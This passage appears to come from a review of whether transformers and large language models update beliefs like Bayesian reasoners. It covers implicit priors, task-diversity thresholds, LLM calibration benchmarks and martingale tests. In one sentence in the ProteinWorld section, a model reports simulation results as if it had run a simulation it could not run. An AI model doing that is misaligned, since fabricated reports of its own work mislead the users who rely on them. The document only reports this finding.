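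The prior also comes from the training data, not from the beliefs of a later user. Suppose a developer trains a network only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers, and a user then enters 54 heads and 46 tails from a fair coin. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, so an excess of eight heads makes those odds 65,536 to 1. The optimal network would give the next toss a probability of heads of almost exactly 0.8. A network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases would give 0.54, and both networks would be conditionalizing correctly on their own priors.

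Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on these two priors and tested them on the same sequences, generated by coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 forecasts, the transformer trained on the two-coin prior had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

### Conditioning by definition

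This result is much stronger than the one from the opening section, which requires no training. A language model's probability q for a text is the product of its forecasts for the successive tokens, so dividing the probability of the prompt and answer together by the probability of the prompt leaves the product of the forecasts for the answer. Any model with fixed weights therefore conditions q exactly on its prompt, even if its weights are random and q is a distribution over gibberish. A network that can read only the last hundred flips of a coin also conditions exactly, because under its distribution older flips add no information about the next one once the last hundred are known.

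The log-loss result is more substantial because it concerns q itself, and gives a reason to expect q to be close to P, the distribution that generated the training data. But P may not be a sensible distribution for the user's problem. This is a particular concern for language models, because few documents in their training data look like prompts.

### How an unnatural prompt can identify a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) address this mismatch in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". A biography typically moves from a person's name to their nationality and then their occupation. It rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is very improbable text, yet a language model can complete it with "Polish".

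In their theory, every document has a hidden concept, such as the typical layout of a biography. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and produces a token from each. The language model has to infer a document's concept to predict the document well. A prompt consists of n examples that share one concept, θ*, and are separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

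After n examples, the likelihood of a rival concept θ, relative to θ*, is exp(n × r), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially. The tokens inside each example favour θ*, but the odd jumps between examples could favour a rival. Xie and colleagues prove that the model will identify the right concept if, for every rival,

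Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side adds up the evidence from the k tokens of an example, and the right side bounds how much one junction can mislead. If each example supplies 2 nats of evidence against a rival concept and a junction can mislead by at most 1.5, the correct concept gains at least 0.5 nats on that rival per example. After ten examples, its odds against the rival have grown by a factor of at least e⁵, about 148. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding junctions. Some rivals may be too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition, but they also give similar answers, and the extra error they can cause falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

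The theorem assumes that the language model matches its training distribution perfectly, that the training data include the right concept, and that this concept makes no transition impossible. Its conclusion covers only the model's top answer. That conclusion holds whether the model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the theorem doesn't show that the model's credences are right.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million artificial tokens from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data came from a single concept, and when the data contained every possible transition at random. It also failed for concepts outside the original five, as one would expect from a learner whose prior excludes them.

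Their results also show that average loss can be a poor guide to behaviour on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 84.7 percent of prompts correctly. A recurrent network had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 95.8 percent correctly. In some settings, a transformer was less accurate with the first few examples than with none, perhaps because the unnatural format interfered with prediction at first. Reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some dependence on order would be consistent with Bayesian inference here, because in a hidden Markov model the transitions between examples are also evidence.

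### Generalizing beyond the training tasks

If training gave language models a prior over only their training tasks, they should do poorly on new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this in a setting where they could calculate the Bayesian answer. Each task was a linear regression with a hidden vector of eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. They drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution and trained a transformer on only those M tasks, with new examples for each prompt.

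Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. The first has a prior that assigns equal probability to each of the M training vectors and zero to all others. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, and later papers call it the memorizing solution. The second is ridge regression, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior over all vectors. It performs slightly worse on the training tasks but is the best possible predictor for new ones.

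With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more sequences made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor, as the log-loss result would suggest. Above it, more sequences made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the memorizing solution would have had a lower training loss. A shortage of data does not obviously explain this, because with 32,768 tasks the standard training run included about 3,900 sequences from each.

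Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had memorized the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each training vector in the memorizing prior with a Gaussian centered on it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed the resulting predictor. A built-in bias toward ridge regression does not explain the results either, because when the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, the transformer learned the predictor that is optimal for that distribution.

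The threshold depended on the network and its training. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Doubling the number of weights in each task roughly doubled the threshold, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

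The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian relative to the training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a broader prior. Above the threshold, the transformer's forecasts still looked like those of a conditionalizer, but it conditioned a different distribution from the one that would have minimized its loss. This difference made it useful on new tasks. The log-loss result therefore predicts the outcome well when there are few tasks but fails when there are many.

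### When generalization fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed similar transformers, with 2.65 million weights, throughout training. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorizing solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Its error on new tasks fell and later rose, an effect that Panwar and colleagues had observed before. In this range, training for longer lowers the training loss but eventually makes the network worse at learning new tasks.

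Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between fit and complexity. They borrow a formula from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models where many different weights give the same predictions. After n training examples, the posterior favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n,

if smaller terms are ignored. Here λ, the local learning coefficient, acts as an effective number of parameters. Because n grows faster than log n, a simple solution can win at first and a more accurate, more complex one can win later. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a λ that is 50 higher. The formula then favours ridge regression until about 54,500 examples. Adding tasks brings the two losses closer together, and if the difference falls to 0.005, the switch comes only after about 117,000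 examples.

The measurements partly support this account. As the number of tasks grew, the difference in loss shrank, and λ for the memorizing networks rose past the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalization began. But λ unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, and those networks may not have fully memorized the tasks.

The formula also implies that the network should always eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they don't settle on one. The theory describes a posterior over weights, which, as earlier sections showed, ordinary training approximates only loosely. So the trade-off plausibly explains why generalization fades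 at moderate diversity, but not yet why it lasts at high diversity.

### Recovering a model's prior from its own text

In both of these experiments, the evidence about a transformer's prior comes from which reference predictor it resembles. This can be misleading because different priors can produce very similar forecasts. For the first flip of a coin, a uniform prior over the coin's bias and a prior split evenly between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 both give heads a probability of 1/2. After one head, the forecasts are 0.667 and 0.680, and after two they are 0.750 and 0.765. Yet the uniform prior assigns probability 0.2 to a bias between 0.4 and 0.6, while the split prior assigns it zero.

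*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a regression example in which two posteriors have the same average prediction for a new point. One puts most of its probability near that average, while the other puts most of it well above and well below. Comparing average predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did, cannot distinguish the two. Complete forecasts after every possible history would distinguish any two exchangeable distributions, but experimenters can test only a limited number of prompts.

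Aswadi and colleagues instead recover the prior and posterior from text the model generates. For a coin, they give the model some flips, sample a long continuation from its forecasts, and calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence. That share is one draw from the model's implicit posterior over the coin's bias, and repeating the process gives many draws. Starting from an empty prompt gives draws from the implicit prior. The same method gave the implied posterior of the simple flip counter in the opening section.

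For a transformer trained on flips of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior, the method produced a nearly uniform distribution from an empty prompt. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the draws closely followed Beta(6,28), the correct posterior. A regression transformer trained on eight tasks had an implicit prior concentrated near those eight, and its posterior after a familiar kind of prompt matched the memorizing solution. After a prompt from a new task, its posterior matched neither that solution nor ridge regression.

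The method also reproduced the diversity threshold and the temporary generalization in regression, Markov chains and draws of coloured balls from urns. Wurgaft and others had studied the urn setting in 2025. In that setting, the threshold appeared in the implicit posterior but not in the next-item forecasts at the same prompt length, which is a good practical reason to look beyond the forecasts.

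The method assumes that the model's continuations eventually behave like exchangeable data or, in Markov chain tasks, like a Markov chain. A trained network isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. Aswadi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the mismatch on new regression tasks came from the transformer's beliefs or from a failure of this condition.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulation altogether. They estimate the width of the implicit posterior from how much the model's forecasts moved as it read the real data. If Δₖ is the change in the forecast after flip k, the estimated variance of the coin's bias after n flips is

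(1/n²) Σₖ k² Δₖ².

At flip k, an exact Bayesian's forecast moves by roughly 1/k of its error, so multiplying the squared move by k² cancels the shrinking step size. This leaves the ordinary variance of the flips divided by n. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.0145, the same as the true posterior's. Fortini and colleagues prove that the estimate is valid under weaker conditions than the martingale property, and a transformer trained on coin flips appeared to meet them. But they also cite tests in which TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network and one of the best predictors for small tables of data, violated the martingale property.

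### Predicting a transformer's mistakes

A stricter test is whether Bayesian theory can predict a transformer's errors in situations absent from its training. Feder and Urbanke built artificial languages in which evidence about one token helps predict what follows another. They compared transformers with an exact Bayesian predictor that is given the family of languages and the prior but not the parameters of the current sequence.

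In one family, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently. The code linking symbols to pairs differs in every sequence, so the learner has to discover it. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's excess loss, measured against a forecaster who knew the parameters, was 0.038 bits per token. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, no better than the 0.124 of a Bayesian who ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an excess loss of 0.040 in both runs. The hidden structure was therefore learnable, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

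In another family, the code was fixed. The experimenters scrambled the labels without changing the transformer's weights, so the familiar code no longer split the tokens into independent values. The theory predicted that a Bayesian predictor would keep losing about 2.24 bits per token, however long the context. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor was losing 2.30 bits per token and the transformer 2.31. Neither could learn the new structure because their shared prior excluded it.

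They also changed the rules for both values partway through a sequence. The theory predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits at token 1,024, twice the extra loss for a change to one value. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. The doubling alone is weak evidence, since any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show it. However, the transformer's losses also followed the exact predictor's through the jump and the slow recovery.

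Two further tests used sequences from the training families. In the first, transformers used general token frequencies to predict what would follow an unfamiliar token, but only when their training family made those frequencies informative. In the second, using the order of the tokens as well as their frequencies helped where the theory predicted. In one setting, the benefit was 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer.

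These results are consistent with the diversity threshold, because Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every sequence. There was no fixed list of tasks to memorize, so the prior that minimized the loss was also the one that generalized. Their transformers had at most 26 million weights. Feder and Urbanke note that the agreement in loss doesn't prove that the networks compute a posterior. The same forecasts might come from another procedure, such as a form of gradient descent inside the network's layers. They also suggest that the match should fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, which is a serious concern for models trained on ordinary text.

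### When the learner chooses its own evidence

The case is harder when a model's actions determine what evidence it receives. Suppose a gambler must choose among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian strategy, draws one set of payouts from the posterior at each turn and plays the machine that would be best if those payouts were correct. Under ideal conditions, a transformer trained to predict the best machine from a record of plays should choose each machine with the same probability as Thompson sampling does.

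Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether transformers trained this way sample from the posterior. In the simplest problems, a Bayesian needs to know only how many times the gambler played each machine and the total payout from each. They therefore changed the records without changing these totals, either by sorting the plays by reward or by replacing a machine's individual rewards with values close to their average. The transformers' action probabilities changed systematically in every test.

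This is clear evidence that the networks do not implement the Bayesian rule for all inputs. It is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, because long records sorted by reward practically never occur in training, and the log-loss result guarantees nothing about them. Chen and colleagues also built a version that ignores order by design, so it necessarily passed the sorting test, but it still failed when they replaced the rewards.

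They also ran martingale tests, in which a model continues the record with imagined plays and its action probabilities should stay the same on average. The tests need a model that also predicts rewards, so they trained two new versions. One predicts the best machine and the reward from it, and it failed every test. But an exact Bayesian trained to predict the same things could fail too. Suppose machine A is known to win half the time, while B's win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The credence that B is better is 1/2, and if B is better, its expected win rate is 3/4. A model that generates rewards from the best machine would make B win three quarters of B's imagined plays. If the model then treats those results as ordinary evidence, its average credence that B is better rises from 0.50 to 0.56 after a single imagined play.

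The other version predicts the next action and reward in the record, so this objection does not apply to it. It failed the martingale test in all but two settings, although in one type of problem it earned almost as much as Thompson sampling. With 5,000 imagined continuations, each test could detect even a small drift, and the p-values do not measure the drift's size. Still, the model could make good decisions without consistent Bayesian updating.

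## Do large language models weigh evidence in a prompt as Bayes' theorem says?

The transformers in the previous section mostly learned from artificial data, so the experimenters knew which prior the training implied. Ordinary language models learn from text people wrote for other purposes, and nobody knows what prior over coins, illnesses or film tastes that text implies. It also isn't obvious which of a model's outputs are its credences.

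### Obtaining a credence

Suppose a prompt lists some coin flips and then begins a sentence about how the next one landed. An experimenter can read the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" and rescale them to add up to 1. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) chose this method because they found repeated sampling unreliable. The method requires access to token probabilities, which they could not get for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

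Counting answers over repeated samples estimates the same probabilities, but with noise. If the probability of heads is 0.7, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.05. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that favours likely tokens when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.7, a 0.7 probability of heads becomes 0.77.

The probability a model writes down when asked can differ from its token probabilities. A token probability partly reflects how people write, so a model might favour "heads" because the word is more common than "tails" and still answer "0.5" when asked about a fair coin. The chain-rule guarantee from the opening section applies to the probability that the model writes "0.5", but not to the number 0.5 itself. A model could therefore state a 90 percent chance of rain and a 90 percent chance of no rain while its distribution over texts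 remained coherent.

Models also often favour an option in a multiple-choice test because of its position. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each question several times, putting each answer in every position, and average the probabilities for each answer. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 as option A and 0.5 as option B, they record 0.6. Averaging removes the bias exactly only if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability, whichever answer is there.

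### A wrong prior or a wrong update

A wrong credence can come from a bad prior or from a bad response to the evidence. Suppose we flip one of two coins, each equally likely to have been chosen. The first lands heads 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 0.75/0.25, or 3. The table compares an exact Bayesian with two other learners. One has a prior that wrongly favours the second coin. The other has the right prior but gives each flip half its proper weight in log odds.

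| Learner | Odds at the start | After two heads | After six heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 729 to 1 |
| Wrong prior | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| Weak updates | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

After two heads, both faulty learners have a credence of 0.75 when it should be 0.90, so their answers alone can't distinguish them, but the change in their odds can. Two heads multiply the odds by 9 for the learner with the wrong prior, as they should, but by only 3 for the weak updater. The wrong prior leaves the odds off by a constant factor of 3, whereas the weak updater's error grows to a factor of 27 after six heads.

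The model that updates too weakly might be conditionalizing correctly with the wrong likelihoods. If it assigns the two coins a 63 and 37 percent chance of landing heads, each head should multiply the odds on the first coin by only about 1.7. To show that an update is wrong, an experimenter has to measure the model's own likelihoods or state the correct ones in the prompt.

### Coin flips

Gupta and colleagues tested several open models with up to about 8 billion weights, along with the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion. Before seeing any coin flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model how often the coin landed heads had little effect unless developers had trained it to follow instructions, and the other models kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin's bias. Three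 flips improved the forecasts considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully match the bias. Larger Pythia models were no better than smaller ones at forecasting from flips.

One experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the models update incorrectly, although the paper concludes that most deviations came from poor priors instead. They showed the models 100 flips of a coin whose bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They then fitted a forgetting factor γ, which multiplies the old counts of heads and tails before each new flip and equals 1 in ordinary Bayesian updating. The best fits were 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.47 for its instruction-trained version and 0.33 for OLMoE. In the long run, the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the forecast, so it would supply 12 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's forecast and 67 percent of OLMoE's. For an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior,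 the hundredth flip counts for about 1 percent.

This coin did change, so some discounting of earlier flips was reasonable. But the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models, and the lowest are hard to justify because they leave almost all the weight on the last two or three flips.

BayesBench tests seven instruction-trained models from 2024, three from the Llama 3 family and four from Qwen 2.5, with 3 to 70 billion weights. Its simplest task also uses 100 coin flips with a fixed bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The flips usually arrive one per message, and the Bayesian reference starts from a uniform prior. The prompt includes the running totals of heads and tails, so calculating the correct forecast takes only one or two additions and a division.

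The models' forecasts generally moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' often went too far towards 0 or 1. A bad prior is unlikely to explain the errors at the end of the sequence, because by then it would have little effect. For example, a prior worth ten extra heads would raise the forecast after 75 heads in 100 flips only from 0.745 to 0.768.

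Samanta and colleagues also varied how many flips of the same coin each message contained. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the average distance from the Bayesian forecast was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100 in one message. The difference between formats shrank in larger models, but those models still tended to go too far.

### Using the model's own likelihoods

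Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoid the question of which prior is right. One of their prompts is about a speaker's favourite author. They measure how much the odds of Jane Austen over William Shakespeare change when the speaker first says "I prefer reading social observers." Bayes' theorem predicts this change from the model's own likelihoods:

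log posterior odds − log prior odds = log [P(evidence given Austen) / P(evidence given Shakespeare)].

The prior odds are subtracted on the left, so a model that starts out heavily biased towards Shakespeare can still pass.

This equation doesn't automatically hold for a language model. The posterior comes from a text that gives the evidence before the author, while the likelihoods come from texts that give the author first. The chain rule applies within each text, but Bayes' theorem also requires the joint probability to be the same in both orders, and the model's design doesn't ensure that.

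Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for models from five families. None of the models had more than about 15 billion weights, and none had been fine-tuned after pretraining. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Across all the models, this correlation increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights (r = 0.906).

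A model that halved every update would still have a perfect correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show that the updates are the right size. If they were, the slope of observed against predicted changes would be 1, but it was below 1 for every model. For the 8-billion-weight Llama it was 0.457, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 would typically multiply them by about 2.7. The slope was usually closer to 1 in larger models.

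Some of this shortfall may come from the measurements. A sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as on what it asserts, which adds noise to the predicted changes and flattens the slope. Consistent with this, Imran and colleagues found shallower slopes when the evidence was less probable text. It is therefore uncertain how much the models underweight the evidence itself.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also describe updates in log odds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that a certain persona, such as a narcissist, would give, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Their formula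 is

log odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−α),

where b is the prior log odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. (This γ is unrelated to the discount in the coin experiment.) On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

The fit is impressive, but it supports a looser claim than Bayes' theorem. If the examples are independent given the persona, each should multiply the odds by the same factor on average, which would make α zero. Bigelow and colleagues instead assume that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count for only ten times as much as one. A Bayesian could also discount examples that seemed to repeat one another, but the formula doesn't derive α from such a judgement. The paper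 argues that steering changes the prior, but the formula can't show this, because one extra piece of evidence would also add a constant to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so individual answers could depart from it much further.

### From a hidden cause to a forecast

In BayesBench's second task, a model gets 50 film ratings from a new user. The prompt describes four types of user by their average rating for each film, and identifies the films by labels instead of titles. The model has to infer the user's type and predict the rating of another film. The table gives the average distance between the model's credences and those of an exact Bayesian, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

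| Model | Credences about the user's type | Forecast of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The largest models came closest to the Bayesian reference in estimating the user's type, but their rating forecasts were further off than those of the smallest models. Part of the gap between the models and the reference is unavoidable, because the reference uses data on how often each type gives each number of stars, including for the film in question, and the descriptions in the prompt omit these frequencies. But the missing information doesn't explain why larger models did worse than smaller ones with the same prompt.

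When Samanta and colleagues added a sentence naming the type that the model considered most likely, several models predicted ratings better. An exact Bayesian would gain nothing on average from this reminder, because its forecast already averages over the types, weighted by its credences. Without the reminder, these models' predictions failed to use something the models had inferred about the user.

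The remaining two tasks have no exact Bayesian answer, so Samanta and colleagues check whether irrelevant changes affect the model's judgement. In one, the model reads a Reddit post about a personal conflict and predicts whether readers blamed the poster. The models were more lenient when they discussed the conflict with a simulated poster than when they only read the same facts. In larger models this bias shrank as the models received more of the facts, much as the effect of a wrong prior would, but it often persisted in smaller ones.

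The other task is medical triage, where simulated patients may exaggerate or play down their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 0.8, but they didn't reliably correct for it. Even with patients who reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54 and 95 percent of urgent cases, often by calling them emergencies. Five of the seven models also gave the correct urgency level a lower probability when they talked with such a patient than when they read the symptoms.

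### Dutch books and invented proteins

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models, including some that can write out their reasoning before answering. They first asked three models for probabilities of real future events and looked for Dutch books, as in the opening section. These examples come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each question asked in a separate chat. The last column shows the least an agent would lose by trading $1 tickets at those prices.

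| Event | Stated probability | Related event | Stated probability | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date | 35% | It does not | 88% | $0.23 |
| Nvidia's share price closes below $150 in 2026 | 80% | It closes below $140 | 90% | $0.10 |
| At least 1,000 people die in a conflict between India and Pakistan | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% | $0.07 |

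When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, they found violations in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. The rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for the open model Gemma-4-31B when they asked the questions in a single chat.

The high rate somewhat overstates the problem. Each stated number was a single sample at a temperature of 0.7, and any mismatch counted as a violation. Even if a model's answers averaged 35 and 65 percent, two individual answers often wouldn't add up to exactly 100. One pair of questions also treats "block" and "strike down" as equivalent, though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But sampling noise is still a defect for a user who relies on one answer, and a gap of 23 points is hard to dismiss. The low rate within one chat is weaker evidence of stable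 credences, because a model that has its earlier answer of 35 percent in the context can subtract it from 100.

All of these bets concern credences at one time, so avoiding a Dutch book here doesn't show how a model updates. To test updating, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, where a model has to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt states the prior and every probability distribution needed, so a mistake can't be explained by an unusual prior or unusual likelihoods.

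In one example, four proteins are equally likely before a measurement of −1.466. The probability density of that result is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. The odds of Xylocorein over Nebulase should therefore rise from 1 to about 29, which gives Xylocorein a probability of 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643, or odds of only 1.8. It ranked the proteins correctly but gave the evidence far too little weight. With reasoning, it calculated each density, applied Bayes' theorem and gave 0.967.

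Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning, and none updated accurately. By the end, the models gave the correct protein an average probability more than 30 percentage points below that given by a Bayesian program that also chose its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason, and when they did, their answers were almost exact. Their mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors or calculations that ran out of space, and they often rechecked correct answers for thousands of tokens.

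Reasoning alone was not enough for a harder version of the problem, in which the likelihoods have no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported results as if it had. In one case, it gave a protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct answer was about 0.26. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 0.266.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, where the model guesses an animal from yes-or-no answers. The likelihoods are not given, so the reference posterior comes from the model's own judgements about the answer to each question for each animal. The test therefore measures internal consistency, much as Imran and colleagues' does. Reasoning helped again, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Part of the gain from reasoning may be due to how they measured credences,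 since they used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated numbers for models with it. ProteinWorld avoids this problem because the models always state their probabilities.

The contrast with BayesBench may arise because BayesBench reads a model's credences from the probabilities of single letters, which leaves the model no room to write out a calculation. A model that can apply Bayes' theorem in writing may still have token probabilities that do not follow it.

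Even models that reason can start from the wrong assumptions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. With at most one yes-or-no feature per case, GPT-5.5 and several other leading models made no serious errors when they reasoned. With five features, errors in belief reappeared in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correct answer depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not include this information. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues recalculated the answers on the assumption that it mattered which features were present. Some of the apparent failures to update were therefore probably reasonable inferences from different assumptions about the data.

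### Teaching a model to update

Developers can also train a model to update better. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did so in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), using a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recommendations of an assistant that applies Bayes' theorem exactly, including its mistaken early guesses, and another copy on the user's true choices.

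*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) retested these models, mainly the versions based on the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. The copy trained on Bayesian answers matched the Bayesian's recommendation 84 percent of the time, and the copy trained on true choices matched it 69 percent of the time. The original model was close to the 33 percent expected by chance.

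A model learns more from a Bayesian's guesses than from the true choices because the guesses depend only on the evidence that the model has seen. A true choice also depends on preferences that the earlier rounds have not revealed, so it is a noisy signal of what to infer from those rounds. True choices should still be enough in the long run, because the best forecast of them is the posterior predictive, by the log-loss result in the previous section.

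The comparison favours the first copy because the test rewards the answers it learned to imitate. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore looked for signs of Bayesian inference beyond the recommendations. When the first copy disagreed with the Bayesian, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the Bayesian's second choice and 17 percent to the Bayesian's last choice, while the other copy gave 48 and 26 percent. The first copy's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Bayesian's (0.61 against 0.30).

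They then trained linear formulas, called probes, to recover the Bayesian's credences about the user from each model's activations. This worked better for the copy trained on Bayesian answers, and transplanting its internal beliefs into the other copy transferred part of its advantage. Across conversations, however, more accurate internal beliefs did not predict better recommendations. The training seems to have given the model useful beliefs about these users and a partly separate ability to act on them.

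This looks more like a learned skill than a general updating rule, and Sun and colleagues' training experiments support that reading. They used reinforcement learning to reward some models for accurate probabilities and others for good decisions. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the probabilities better but did not necessarily help the decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved the decisions more than the stated probabilities. Training on both improved both, including on decision problems with unfamiliar costs, but the gains depended on asking for answers in the same format as in training. Conditionalization does not depend on format, because a correctly updated credence is available for every question and every bet.

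## What do failed martingale tests show?

Many tests of in-context learning compare a model with a Bayesian whose prior the experimenters chose, so a model can fail just by starting from a different prior. Falck and colleagues devised a test that depends much less on the prior. They had a model continue a series of observations and checked whether its average forecast drifted as its own output was added to its context.

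The motivating example for the test is a drug trial with 100 patients. To decide whether to stop the trial early, the company gives a language model the first 50 results and has it generate the other 50 many times. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's forecast for the next real patient. If they do, the model's forecast for patient 100 will differ from its forecast for patient 51, although the two patients are interchangeable. The test therefore checks the c.i.d. condition from the opening section, which requires the same forecast for every future observation.

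### How the test works

Each run begins with n real observations in the prompt. The model then generates m more, one at a time, and each is added to the prompt before the next is generated. Falck and colleagues repeated this J times (usually 200) and calculated three statistics. In the formulas below, z(i) is the ith generated observation in a run.

The first statistic compares the two halves of the continuations:

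T₁ = (2/Jm) Σ [g(z(i)) − g(z(i + m/2))],

where the sum covers every continuation and every i from 1 to m/2. For coin flips, g(z) is z itself, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so T₁ is the share of heads in the first half minus the share in the second. For Gaussian data they also used z², which reveals changes in spread.

The second compares each observation's link to the next one with its link to one further on:

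T₂ = (1/Jm) Σ z(i) × [z(i + 1) − z(i + k)].

If a head makes another head more likely on the next flip but not k flips later, T₂ is positive. Under the c.i.d. condition, T₁ and T₂ are both zero on average.

The third measures how uncertain the model is about the source of the data:

T₃ = upper quartile of θ̂ − lower quartile of θ̂,

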